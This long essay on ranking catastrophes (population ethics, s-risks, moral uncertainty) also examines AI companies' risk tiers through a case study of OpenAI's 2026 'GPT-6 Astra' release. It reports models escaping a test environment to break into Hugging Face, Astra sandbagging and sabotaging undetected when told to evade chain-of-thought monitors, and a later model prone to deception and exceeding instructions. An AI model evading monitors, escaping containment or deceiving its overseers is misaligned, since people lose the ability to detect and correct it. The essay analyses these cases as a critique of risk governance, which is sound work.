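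Necessitarians count only the people who will exist whatever we choose. This makes the badness of an outcome depend on which other outcomes are available. Suppose, unrealistically, that the same trillion people would be born in the free future and under the dictatorship. If those are the only two options, all of them count, and the dictatorship is terrible. If extinction is a third option, none of them count, because they wouldn't exist under extinction. A severity scale can't work like this, since the dictatorship is the same in both cases.

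David Heyd and Ralf Bader hold that outcomes with different numbers of people are incomparable. If so, neither the dictatorship nor mass suffering could be ranked against extinction, and catastrophes would not form a single order. But their view also has an implausible implication: if adding one person turned everyone else's life from bliss into hell, the result would not be worse. Greaves accepts that the ranking of populations may have some gaps, but not gaps this large.

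Many people who are neutral about adding happy lives still think that adding miserable ones makes the world worse. Philosophers call this the asymmetry. It gives the right answer about a future of pure misery, but a strange one about mixed futures. Suppose happy future lives add nothing, miserable ones count as minus 50, and extinction costs only the 320 billion units that people now alive would lose. Extinction would then be better than a future in which 0.65% of lives are miserable and all the others are happy. (The exact break-even point is 0.64%.)

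### Fates worse than extinction

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (David Althaus and Lukas Gloor, 2016) defines suffering risks, or s-risks, as risks of events that cause "cosmically significant" amounts of suffering, relative to the suffering otherwise expected in the future. Althaus and Gloor object that the term "existential risk" lumps such events together with extinction. Grey and Segerie nevertheless treat s-risks as a special class of existential risk.

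In *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, DiGiovanni distinguishes suffering that is a side effect of some large project, suffering that someone causes on purpose, and suffering that arises in nature. Althaus and Gloor give examples involving AI. A system indifferent to suffering might create vast numbers of suffering minds to work in its factories or populate its simulations. In a conflict, one side might extort concessions from a more compassionate opponent by threatening to create suffering.

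Extinction and mass suffering can also happen together. *Risks of Astronomical Suffering (S-risks)* gives the example of an AI system that wipes out humanity and then simulates many suffering alien civilisations. Anyone who gives extinction a fixed score therefore has to assume that nothing terrible comes afterwards.

It doesn't take an unusual moral theory to rank mass suffering as worse than extinction. If a trillion future lives are worth minus 20 each, their combined value is minus 20 trillion on the total view and minus 30 trillion with a critical level of 10, while the loss to people now alive from extinction is only 0.32 trillion. The main disagreement is about futures that contain both happiness and suffering. Few people would prefer extinction to the future in Althaus and Gloor's example of an s-risk, where an event creates 10^25 unhappy beings alongside 10^35 happy ones, or one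 for every ten billion.

The ranking of a future that contains both happiness and suffering depends on how much happiness it takes to outweigh a given amount of suffering, which Althaus and Gloor call a normative exchange rate. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) personally estimates that bads such as suffering deserve roughly 4 to 10 times as much weight as goods such as happiness. Suppose 900 billion future lives are worth 50 each and 100 billion are worth minus 50. This future is worth 25 trillion if suffering has a weight of 4, but minus 5 trillion if it has a weight of 10. The second result is worse than extinction, so even one person's range of estimates can be too wide to settle the ranking.

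Althaus and Gloor compare preventing extinction to buying lottery tickets for the future. They consider this worthwhile only if the expected ratio of happiness to suffering is higher than the ratio one thinks is needed for happiness to outweigh suffering. They think the expected ratio is probably above one, provided that extreme happiness and extreme suffering count equally. But they reject the ratio of a million to one that some effective altruists suggested to them, partly because technology has so far worsened humanity's treatment of animals.

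Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters involving suffering, extinction*, denies that missing future happiness is a loss. On this view, a lifeless planet isn't a disaster, and extinction is bad because of the suffering and death of those who go through it. Knutsson also argues that it may be right to drive a little too fast to save an injured person from chronic pain, but not to expose pedestrians to the same danger just to make somebody's pleasure more intense. Knutsson likens settling space in the hope of a wonderful future to the second case, because the people who would suffer if it went badly have not consented and are not the people who would benefit if it went well.

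This is a good argument against gambling with other people's lives, but it doesn't show how bad extinction is. Someone could agree that imposing the gamble is wrong and still think an empty universe would be a great loss. The argument also seems to count against having children, since every child runs some risk of terrible suffering, and most people would see that implication as a reason to doubt the argument.

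### Losing most of the future's value while humanity survives

In the worked example, the dictatorship keeps only a tenth of the free future's value on the total view. Moving from freedom to dictatorship loses 45 trillion units, and extinction would lose only about 5 trillion more, so Parfit's large gap now lies between two outcomes in which humanity survives.

MacAskill argues that losses like this deserve about as much attention as extinction. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of avoiding extinction and other near-total losses this century, and that if it does, the future will be 10% as good as the best feasible one. Removing the risk entirely would gain 2% of the best feasible value (20% × 10%). Making every surviving future as good as possible would gain 72% (80% × 90%), which is 36 times as much. This calculation compares opportunities, not the severity of outcomes, and MacAskill is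 unsure how much anyone can improve the far future. But it assumes that a future at 10% has lost nine-tenths of what extinction would destroy, which is a claim about severity.

In the second essay, Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that even a free, rich and happy society could lose most of its potential value through a single mistake, for example about how to treat digital minds. Their simple model multiplies five independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Each factor averages 0.5, but the product averages only about 0.03.

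*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that MacAskill's model multiplies positive numbers, so its result can never be negative, although the future could easily be worse than nothing. The model therefore can't represent mass suffering, which is a serious gap for anyone who wants to rank catastrophes. MacAskill does take the risk of such suffering (s-risk) seriously, but he focuses on making good futures better.

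The scale can also give very different outcomes almost the same score. Moorhouse and MacAskill give extinction a score of 0 and the best feasible future a score of 1. If value grows in proportion to the resources a civilisation uses, an ideal society that filled the Milky Way would score one 20-billionth, because it could have settled 20 billion galaxies. A utopia confined to the solar system, a permanent dictatorship and extinction would all score at or near 0. Severity tiers based on this scale would group them together, so they wouldn't help anyone decide which to prevent first.

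Putting a ceiling on value would avoid this, but Moorhouse and MacAskill find that most theories with a ceiling are just as demanding. On one version, a future falls short of "mostly great" if as little as one part in 10^22 of its resources goes to bad things. They also assume that any two futures can be compared, which they call a "very substantive assumption".

### What the impossibility theorems show

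A better theory might seem able to avoid all of these costs. Parfit hoped to find one, but also discovered a reason for doubt, the Mere Addition Paradox. It involves three populations:

- A: one billion people at 50.
- A+: the same billion people at 50, and another billion at 20 who never have any contact with them.
- B: two billion people at 40.

It is hard to believe that A+ is worse than A, since the extra people have lives worth living and harm nobody. B seems better than A+, because people in the worse-off half gain 20 each while those in the better-off half lose only 10 each. But many people think B is worse than A. These three judgements contradict each other, because if B is worse than A and A+ is worse than B, then A+ must be worse than A.

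Someone who goes further and thinks A+ is *better* than A has to accept that B is better than A. Repeating the steps with ever larger and worse-off populations leads to the Repugnant Conclusion.

Gustaf Arrhenius and others have proved more general theorems, each to the effect that no population axiology can satisfy every one of several conditions that most people find compelling. These include avoiding the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions and not preferring inequality for its own sake. Arrhenius has proved similar results about which outcome we ought to choose, so giving up talk of better and worse outcomes doesn't avoid the problem.

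The theorems show that every ranking of populations has an implausible implication, so pointing one out in a rival ranking isn't enough to defend your own. They don't show that extinction, dictatorship and mass suffering have no correct order. The total view ranks every pair of populations, and Greaves notes that it violates only the conditions that rule out the Repugnant Conclusion or something close to it. Torbjörn Tännsjö and Michael Huemer accept that conclusion and explain our dislike of it as a bias. Others avoid the theorems by allowing vague or incomplete rankings, or by letting the comparison of two outcomes depend on which other outcomes are available.

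### Combining theories under uncertainty

In *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*, Greaves and Ord conclude that an honest enquirer should be unsure which axiology is right. They consider several ways to choose under this uncertainty. One is to follow the theory we find most likely, but if that theory has only a 10% chance of being right, we might choose an option that we are 90% sure is much worse. They prefer to treat moral uncertainty like uncertainty about facts, by multiplying the value each theory gives an outcome by the probability that the theory is true, then adding up the results. The total is called expected moral value or expected choiceworthiness.

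This method works well for the total view and a critical level of 10 because both measure well-being in the same units. The dictatorship is worth 5 trillion on the total view and minus 5 trillion on the critical-level view. If the two theories are equally likely, its expected value is 0, the same as if we were certain of a critical level of 5. Extinction is then slightly worse because people now alive would die. The dictatorship becomes worse than extinction once the critical-level view is more than about 53% likely.

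Theories with less in common are harder to combine. Greaves and Ord compare a population of 4 people at welfare level 50 with one of 16 people at level 25. The first has the higher average, but the second has the higher total, 400 against 200. If the average and total views are equally likely, the second population seems better, because it is 200 better on the total view and only 25 worse on the average view. But the average view doesn't specify how large its units are compared with the total view's. If we multiply all its values by a million, the first population seems better. Some philosophers, including Broome, have concluded that such comparisons between theories are impossible.

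There are three main replies:

- Two theories may agree about some cases, and we can use those to match their units. Presentists and supporters of the total view agree on the value of making an existing person better off, for example.
- We can adjust the theories so that each has the same overall spread of values, for instance the same gap between the best and worst outcomes. This works for theories that have nothing in common, but the result can change when we add an option.
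- Each theory may come in many versions with different units, all on one universal scale, and we can assign a probability to each version. This makes the comparison meaningful, but gives no guidance on which versions are likely.

The choice between these methods makes a large difference. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the total view is right and a 99% chance that only existing people count. If we match the two views' units of value using the value of an existing person's life, extinction is 2,050 times as bad as the pandemic. If we instead set the difference in value between extinction and a free future with no catastrophe to be the same on both views, extinction is about 808 times as bad.

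If moral views measure value in the same units, the total view can determine the right choice even for someone who thinks it is probably false. Greaves and Ord imagine that everyone alive gives up 0.1% of their lifetime well-being to reduce the risk of imminent extinction by one in 100,000. They assume that humanity would otherwise last another million years, with 7 billion new people each century. The sacrifice is equivalent to losing 7 million whole lives and saves 700 million on average. The net gain on the total view is therefore 99 times the loss on a person-affecting view, so the sacrifice is justified if the total view has about a one in a hundred chance of being right. With a larger possible future population, an even smaller chance would be enough.

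Critics may see this as a reason to reject the whole method, because it resembles giving your wallet to a stranger who promises an astronomical reward, just because the promise might be true. Greaves and Ord accept that expected value may fail at such tiny probabilities. They reply that the total view is too well supported for us to give it less than about a 1% chance of being true, so protecting against extinction is more like insuring a house. This is a fair reply for extinction, but it would be weaker if the decisive theory were one that almost nobody finds plausible.

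Greaves and Ord also leave out theories on which some outcomes are incomparable, and these are the theories that make a single ranking doubtful. One way to include a critical range from 0 to 10 is to repeat the calculation for every level in the range. If the total view is 70% likely and the critical-range view 30%, the dictatorship is worth between 2 and 5 trillion, so extinction is worse at every level. If the probabilities are reversed, the dictatorship is worth between minus 2 and 5 trillion, so the calculation doesn't settle which is worse.

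## What goes wrong when tiers decide deployment

These questions about ranking remain open, but AI companies still have to decide whether to release their models. An unusually well-documented example is OpenAI's September 2026 release of GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated Critical for cybersecurity.

### The release of GPT-6 Astra

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Astra had no part in the break-in, but early tests soon suggested it was unusually good at hacking. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. A model can reach this threshold by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, or by planning and carrying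 out a new kind of attack when given only a general goal.

OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. It also began monitoring everything the model did as an agent, including during training and tests. Axios suggested in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* that this could be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber risks.

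On 18 August, OpenAI described a wider slowdown. For two weeks it had stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. It also said it would revise the Preparedness Framework. The two-week pause followed the Hugging Face break-in, so the Critical threshold explains only part of the slowdown.

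On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached Critical, and published some of its evidence:

- Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks.
- OpenAI worried that Astra had seen those flaws in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. They were all in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and along the way it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.
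- In tests led by experts, Astra worked out how to take over a computer when a well-protected browser opened a file. It also found a way to go from an ordinary user account to full control of a well-protected operating system.

In the same announcement, OpenAI judged that its safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm. It released Astra two days later, 27 days after its first warning.

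OpenAI initially limited Astra's most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers and planned to give defenders wider access later. It acknowledged that the safeguards would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, even work unrelated to security. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that the company accepted that the limits would also keep some agencies and businesses from fixing their own weaknesses. The delay may harm them. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI describes the present as a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI can give defenders an advantage that may not last.

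OpenAI does not seem to have published a new Preparedness Framework since then. On 28 September, it was still working on a framework to codify its new training practices, according to *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, explains how OpenAI isolates, tests and monitors models, but does not replace the 2025 Preparedness Framework, which therefore appears to be still in force. OpenAI wrote in the 2025 version that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical.

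### Astra was not safer on every count

OpenAI's 1 September announcement and its *Safety overview* (2026) compare Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals, and a chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Safer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity threshold | High | Critical | Sol |
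| Refusals of cyber requests in jailbreak tests | 59% | 91.5% | Astra |
| Attempts to attack surrounding systems in tests based on the Hugging Face incident | 56% of tests | None | Astra |
| Flags for serious misbehaviour in simulated coding tasks | Baseline | About half as many | Astra |
| Control over its own chain of thought | Less | More | Sol |

The last row matters because OpenAI's monitors read the chain of thought to catch misbehaviour, and Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to write down anything incriminating there. When OpenAI told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform on tests, and sometimes commit sabotage, without being detected. OpenAI points out that it had told Astra to hide, and that Astra broke fewer restrictions overall.

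Each model does better than the other on some measures, so the table doesn't establish which is safer. Suppose GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaves seriously in 10 of every 10,000 tasks and the monitors miss 20% of these cases, which leaves two undetected. If Astra misbehaves half as often but the monitors miss 50% of its cases, 2.5 go undetected, so Astra has more undetected misbehaviour despite misbehaving less overall. The miss rates are invented, but with Sol's at 20%, any miss rate above 40% for Astra would give this result.

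Some of the improvements are also less certain than they look. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI explains that it built its fixed set of jailbreak prompts using attacker models told to defeat earlier models, so the earlier models were bound to score badly. However, half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to train Astra, which makes the test more informative. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning that an absence of observed failures does not show that the model is reliable in other settings.

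The label "Critical" covers only the first row of the table. To release Astra, OpenAI also had to weigh the other rows against each other, and its framework gives no formula for doing so.

### A top tier can be too wide

In OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a disaster that kills 51 people in one incident passes the threshold for severe harm. Extinction passes it too, although it kills about 160 million times as many people. Anyone who relies on this category alone can make poor choices between safeguards:

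| | Chance of the disaster before | Chance after | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard A | 2% | 1% | 60 | 0.6 |
| Safeguard B | 0.2% | 0.1% | 10 million | 10,000 |

A company that tries to prevent as many severe disasters as possible would judge Safeguard A ten times as good as Safeguard B, because A lowers the chance of such a disaster by one percentage point. But B saves far more lives on average.

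OpenAI's capability thresholds have a similar problem. The Preparedness Framework lists attacks on military systems, industrial systems and OpenAI's own infrastructure as examples of what a Critical cyber model could lead to. These attacks might differ enormously in severity. The framework also has no threshold above Critical, so a successor to Astra with much stronger hacking skills would get the same label.

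Dominance ranks extinction as worse than an incident with 60 deaths, but a tier that contains both discards that comparison, so this failure doesn't come from assuming a complete ordering. A wide tier is harmless if every outcome in it requires the same response, such as a halt to development, but it is a problem when a company has to choose which outcome to work on first.

Splitting the tier would help, but would bring back the harder question of how to rank different kinds of harm. With new boundaries at one million and one billion deaths, the invented pandemic would fall in the middle band and extinction in the top one. The permanent dictatorship would fall in the lowest, unless someone decided how many deaths its loss of freedom should count as.

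### Small differences at a boundary

OpenAI requires much more of a Critical model than of a High one. Above all, a Critical model needs enough protection during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. When OpenAI changed its estimate of Astra's abilities in early August, much stricter rules took effect almost immediately, although the model might have been no more dangerous than the day before.

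The models responsible for the Hugging Face break-in were on the less strict side of this boundary, because OpenAI had never rated a model Critical before Astra. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated the model's abilities. OpenAI had also reduced its usual safeguards to test the models' full abilities. It believes the safeguards it used for customers at the time would have prevented the incident. A model below Critical was therefore dangerous enough to need protections it didn't have.

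Test results also depend partly on chance. Suppose a company rates a model Critical if it solves at least 16 of 20 tasks in one test. A model that solves 80% of such tasks in the long run would fall short in 37% of test runs, while a slightly weaker model that solves 75% would pass in 41%, so chance could reverse their ratings. OpenAI reduces this problem by considering other evidence as well as scores. It also acted on Astra as soon as it couldn't rule out Critical. This provides a margin of safety, but someone still has to set a cutoff for how much doubt is enough to act.

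The definition of Critical is vague as well. It requires a model to exploit "many" hardened systems. The examples that OpenAI published include a browser, an operating system and a set of flaws in V8. Are these many systems? Reasonable people could disagree, just as they could about how many grains make a heap. (A model can also qualify through the other condition, on new kinds of attack.)

Boundary effects would occur even if everyone agreed on a perfect severity scale, because any cut-off would separate cases that hardly differ. They depend on ranking all harms in a single order only when the cut-off separates different kinds of harm, since it then implies that one kind is worse. A company could soften these effects by tightening its safeguards gradually as a model improves, but outsiders would then find it harder to tell when the company had broken its own rules.

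### Harms that have no tier

OpenAI tracked persuasion as a risk until April 2025. Fortune reported that OpenAI's stated rule had been not to release any model that presented more than a "medium risk", so OpenAI could have held back a model with dangerous powers of persuasion under the framework. The 2025 revision removed this possibility, along with the general rule against releasing models above medium.

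OpenAI said it removed persuasion because it did not fit the company's criteria for severe harms and because many of the problems required society-wide solutions. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it promised to handle persuasion through its rules for how models behave, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of influence operations. It also supported laws on labelling AI-generated content. The second reason has some force, because withholding one model would do little to stop propaganda if similar models were available elsewhere. However, the same is true of cyberattacks, and OpenAI kept that category.

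OpenAI did not specify which of its criteria persuasion did not meet. Measurement seems a bigger obstacle than severity. A test can show whether a model produces a working attack on a browser, but no comparable test shows whether a model could help someone end a democracy. Severity might not be an obstacle, since the invented dictatorship easily exceeds OpenAI's threshold for severe harm. OpenAI's newer framework covers harmful manipulation but still has no tiers for it.

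If persuasion was dropped because it was hard to measure, a complete ordering didn't cause the omission, since nobody ranked persuasion below hacking. But a threshold in deaths and dollars can also exclude a harm by definition. If the dictatorship killed nobody and the economy kept growing, it would not count as a severe harm, however oppressive it was. This exclusion depends on assuming that one scale fits every harm. A separate threshold for political harm would avoid it, and Google's framework shows that a company can include manipulation in its tiers.

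When a harm has no tier, readers may assume it was judged to be minor. Saeri and colleagues warned against this reading of their survey's results on AI welfare, which also fitted the scale badly. Companies have a practical reason to make the same mistake, because work on a risk is easier to justify when that risk can delay a release.

### Harm that builds up

California's law and OpenAI's newer framework count casualties from a single incident. Suppose criminals use AI to attack one hospital network a week, and each attack kills 40 people. The attacks would kill 2,080 people in a year, but none would pass the threshold of 50, while a single attack that killed 51 people would.

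The wording has a practical purpose. An incident has a date and a place, so investigators can often work out which model contributed to it, and a regulator can require that model's developer to report the incident. If the weekly attacks used models from five companies, none would be clearly responsible for the total.

The largest accumulating harms might have no countable incidents. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive risks, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system, from accumulative ones. An accumulative catastrophe starts with many smaller disruptions, such as manipulation, insecurity and economic instability. These disruptions interact and weaken society until a shock it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

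*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes a catastrophe that could happen without a sudden event. Economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on people's work, taxes and cooperation. If AI systems take over more of this work, institutions will have less reason to respond to what people want, and people may lose the power to correct them. Every step might look sensible to the company or government that takes it. Even if no one seizes power, the result could be as permanent as the invented dictatorship.

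OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has no single-incident rule, but a process in which people lose influence would still be hard to include, because the framework tracks capabilities that OpenAI can test in a model. How much influence people lose depends on how many firms and governments replace them with AI, which nobody can find out by testing one model. Each of a company's models could pass every test while the combined effect of its releases and its competitors' releases became catastrophic.

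The tiers miss the larger harm because each assessment covers a single incident or model. Treating severity as a complete ordering doesn't cause this problem, since such an ordering could rank 2,080 deaths in a year above 51 in a day. Adding up harms over a longer period would fix the hospital example, but it would not show which of the many small steps towards disempowerment a government should stop.

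### When a safeguard lowers one harm and raises another

The limits on Astra's cyber functions prevent some successful attacks but allow others by hindering defenders. Suppose that attackers exploit 100 serious flaws in a year under the limits. If everyone had full access, defenders might fix 30 of those flaws in time, but attackers might find others. If attackers exploited 20 new flaws, the total would fall to 90, so the limits would make things worse. If they exploited 50, the total would rise to 120, and the limits would be justified. The decision is difficult because nobody knows the real numbers, but it doesn't require comparing different kinds of harm, since both effects are on the number of successful attacks.

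The limits could also affect who holds power. OpenAI decides which organisations get the most capable tools, and a small group with exclusive access might be able to abuse it. Nothing in the Astra case shows that this has happened, but the invented outcomes illustrate the trade-off. Suppose a restriction cuts the chance of the infrastructure collapse by one percentage point and raises the chance of the dictatorship by half a point:

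| Effect of the restriction | Expected deaths | Expected economic loss |
|---|---|---|
| Collapse less likely | 1,000 fewer | $100 billion less |
| Dictatorship more likely | 50 more | $25 billion more |

Judged by deaths and money alone, the restriction is clearly a good idea. But someone who gives enough weight to a permanent loss of freedom will reject it, and someone who thinks the two outcomes can't be compared may be unable to decide.

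This failure of tiers depends more than the others on a single ordering. The test in OpenAI's cybersecurity rules is whether the cyber risk is low enough, so the reduced chance of collapse counts, but the increased chance of dictatorship effectively gets no weight. A broader review could at least identify the conflict, but a company would need a complete ranking for the review to settle every such case.

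### The case for tiers as commitments

Setting a threshold in advance makes it harder for a company to invent a lenient standard once a profitable model is ready. OpenAI wrote its current definition of a Critical cyber model in April 2025, about 16 months before it applied the same words to Astra. By then it was preparing for an expected stock market listing and had good reasons to release the model quickly. According to the system card, the framework required safeguards even for use inside the company, and OpenAI paused work that did not comply. A commitment should work this way, and this one didn't require anyone to rank catastrophes.

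In February 2026, Anthropic dropped an earlier promise to pause training if a model's capabilities outran the company's ability to control them. On 14 August, a week after OpenAI's first warning, Anthropic maintained that it had no need to pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI, which had a fixed threshold, slowed down, while Anthropic, which relied on an overall argument, did not. But the two companies had different models and had suffered different incidents, so this comparison is only weak evidence that the threshold caused OpenAI to slow down.

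Published tiers also let outsiders check whether a company keeps its commitments. In February 2026, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety commitments, and possibly California's AI safety law, when it released a new coding model. OpenAI disputes the claim (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The group could not have made this accusation if OpenAI had promised only to use good judgement.

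Outsiders can check whether a company has applied a safeguard more easily than whether the safeguard is good enough. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 revision, calls the standard for High models "super vague" and says it is unclear how much assurance would be enough. The problem is worse for Critical models. The framework requires OpenAI to halt development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, but does not yet define that standard. OpenAI then worked out the safeguards, judged them adequate and announced its conclusion along with the Critical rating. It therefore never officially had a Critical model without adequate safeguards, so the halt never clearly applied. OpenAI did slow down in the meantime, but it chose which work could continue.

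A commitment is also weaker if the company can rewrite it whenever it becomes inconvenient. OpenAI relaxed its rule on models above medium risk before it had to apply the new rule to Astra, and announced another revision less than two weeks after its warning about the model. New rules might well be stricter, and keeping outdated ones would be foolish. Someone inside the company also needs the authority to enforce the rules. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, which OpenAI disputes (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

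Astra is better evidence for the forced pause than for any other part of the defence. OpenAI used the weeks after 7 August to isolate its test systems, extend monitoring and improve Astra's refusals. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, called the pause a positive sign and argued that the point of slowing down is to give companies "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards. A capability threshold can start a review, but it can't ensure that the review lasts long enough. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, also considered the pause a legitimate effort, but told Axios that its length and strength would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify alignment.

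The Astra case therefore supports using tiers to trigger a review more than using them to decide a release. It offers little support for the objection that tiers force a company to rank all catastrophes in one order, because OpenAI never compared a cyber disaster with anything else. It better supports the objection that one label leaves out too much, since the model had become both more resistant to misuse and harder to monitor.

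OpenAI's next major decision had even less to do with tiers. In late September it cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). The model had done badly on alignment tests, where it was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to exceed its instructions to finish a task. The High and Critical tiers describe what a model can do, not how it behaves. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company should not be responsible for making it.

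## Deciding without a complete ranking

A government that can't rank a pandemic against a permanent dictatorship may still have to choose between a plan that risks one and a plan that risks the other. Suppose it can release a powerful AI model in two ways that differ only in their risks. Plan X carries a 1% risk of the pandemic, and plan Y carries a 0.1% risk of the dictatorship. The officials agree only that the dictatorship would be between 1 and 100 times as bad as the pandemic.

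Suppose the dictatorship is as severe as *k* pandemics. X then has an expected severity of 0.01 pandemics, and Y has an expected severity of 0.001 × *k* pandemics. Y is better than X if *k* is below 10 and worse if *k* is above 10. The officials' range includes values of *k* both below and above 10, so neither plan ranks above the other.

A small improvement to X wouldn't settle the choice. If its risk falls to 0.9%, the switch point moves from 10 to 9, which is still well inside the range. X would be better for every *k* in the range only if its risk fell below 0.1%, and Y only if its risk fell below 0.01%. The officials could also narrow the range enough to decide by agreeing on whether the dictatorship is worse than ten pandemics, without agreeing on an exact value of *k*.

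Three more plans help to show how the rules for such choices differ:

| Plan | Risk of pandemic | Risk of dictatorship |
|---|---|---|
| X | 1% | None |
| Y | None | 0.1% |
| W | 1% | 0.1% |
| V | 0.98% | 0.04% |
| Z | 0.6% | 0.05% |

### A separate limit for each kind of harm

The simplest rule sets a maximum probability for each kind of harm and blocks any plan that exceeds any of these limits. It requires an estimate of each risk but no value of *k*. The EU code of practice takes this form. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), companies that sign the code must set a measurable threshold for every systemic risk they identify and explain how the thresholds guide their decisions.

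Suppose the limits are 0.7% for the pandemic and 0.07% for the dictatorship. X, V and W exceed the pandemic limit, and Y exceeds the dictatorship limit, so only Z passes. But Z doesn't have the lowest expected severity for any value of *k*, because Y's is lower when *k* is below 12 and X's is lower when *k* is above 8. These limits make sense for someone who wants to keep each catastrophe unlikely, but not for someone who wants to minimize expected severity.

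If the limits are 2% and 0.2%, all five plans pass, including W, which combines the risks of X and Y and is worse than either on any view. The rule doesn't distinguish between plans that pass, so it works better as a first filter than as a way to choose a plan.

The rule also depends on how the regulator divides harms into kinds. If pandemics from known pathogens and pandemics from new ones each have a limit of 0.7%, a plan can carry a total pandemic risk of almost 1.4%. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes how the US Federal Aviation Administration merged three separate limits for the dangers of a rocket launch into one. The agency could do this because all three dangers could be measured in casualties, but nobody has a comparable unit for pandemics and dictatorships.

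Separate limits give no guidance when every option breaks one. Choosing which limit to break then requires some comparison of the harms. Holding a model back doesn't always avoid this choice, because delay has risks too, as it did for defenders who lacked full access to Astra.

### Ranking only where every weighting agrees

Discarding dominated plans removes W, because X has the same pandemic risk and no risk of dictatorship. This step needs no weights, so there is little reason to skip it. However, it leaves four plans. V remains because its pandemic risk is very slightly lower than X's.

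Amartya Sen's intersection approach can rank some pairs of plans even when neither dominates the other. It ranks one plan above another only if that plan is better under every weighting a reasonable person might hold. Even if the dictatorship is only as bad as one pandemic, V's expected severity is 0.0102, against 0.01 for X, and any higher value of *k* makes V worse. X is therefore better than V across the whole range, although it doesn't dominate V.

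Sen first developed the idea for comparing people's welfare. Economists had mostly assumed that one person's gain was either fully comparable with another's loss or not comparable at all. In *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*, Sen (1970) examined the cases in between. For example, we can judge that Nero's gain from the burning of Rome did not outweigh the losses of all the other Romans without knowing an exact exchange rate between his welfare and theirs.

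But the approach often leaves too much unranked, as Cato (2020) points out in *Extending the Intersection Approach*. One of Cato's alternatives, the union approach, treats two options as equally good whenever the criteria conflict. This fills the gaps but can violate transitivity. As in the small-improvement argument, X would have to be exactly as good as Y both before and after its risk fell to 0.9%.

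A partial ranking can still be useful for policy. Miyagishima and Yoshida's *Separable social welfare evaluation without completeness* (2026) gives the example of pandemic response, where people disagree about how much priority the worst-off should have. Its criteria include a principle favouring transfers from better-off to worse-off people, but don't require everyone to agree on how strongly to favour equality. Similarly, officials who disagree about *k* can all accept that it is at least 1.

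The comparison depends heavily on the range, though. If the officials lowered its upper end from 100 to 9, Y would be better than X on every weighting. Data can't show that 100 is reasonable and 101 is not, so whoever sets the range has influence over the result.

### Maximality and E-admissibility

The intersection approach produces a partial ranking, so the officials still need a rule for choosing from it. An option is optimal if it is at least as good as every other option, and maximal if no other is better. X and Y are both maximal, but neither is optimal. Sen argues in *Reason and Justice* (2016) that a maximal option is good enough for a reasoned choice, and that insisting on an optimal one needlessly limits what reasoning can achieve.

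Each value of *k* gives one severity function, so the officials' range gives a set of them. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities*, compares several rules for a similar problem, in which the decision-maker knows the payoffs but has a range of probabilities. Two of the rules also work for a range of severities:

- **Maximality** compares the plans two at a time. It discards a plan if some other plan is better for every value of *k*.
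- **E-admissibility**, which the philosopher Isaac Levi defended, goes through the values of *k* one at a time. It keeps a plan only if that plan is best, or tied for best, for at least one value.

With only two options, the rules always give the same result. Both permit X and Y, which is little help to officials who want a single answer. The rules differ on Z. Maximality permits it because Y is better than Z only when *k* is below 12 and X is better than Z only when *k* is above 8, so neither is better for every *k*. E-admissibility excludes Z because, for every *k*, at least one of X and Y is better.

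The main argument for discarding Z is that the officials could toss a coin between X and Y instead. The toss would give them a 0.5% risk of the pandemic and a 0.05% risk of the dictatorship. Z has the same risk of the dictatorship and a higher risk of the pandemic, so the coin toss dominates it.

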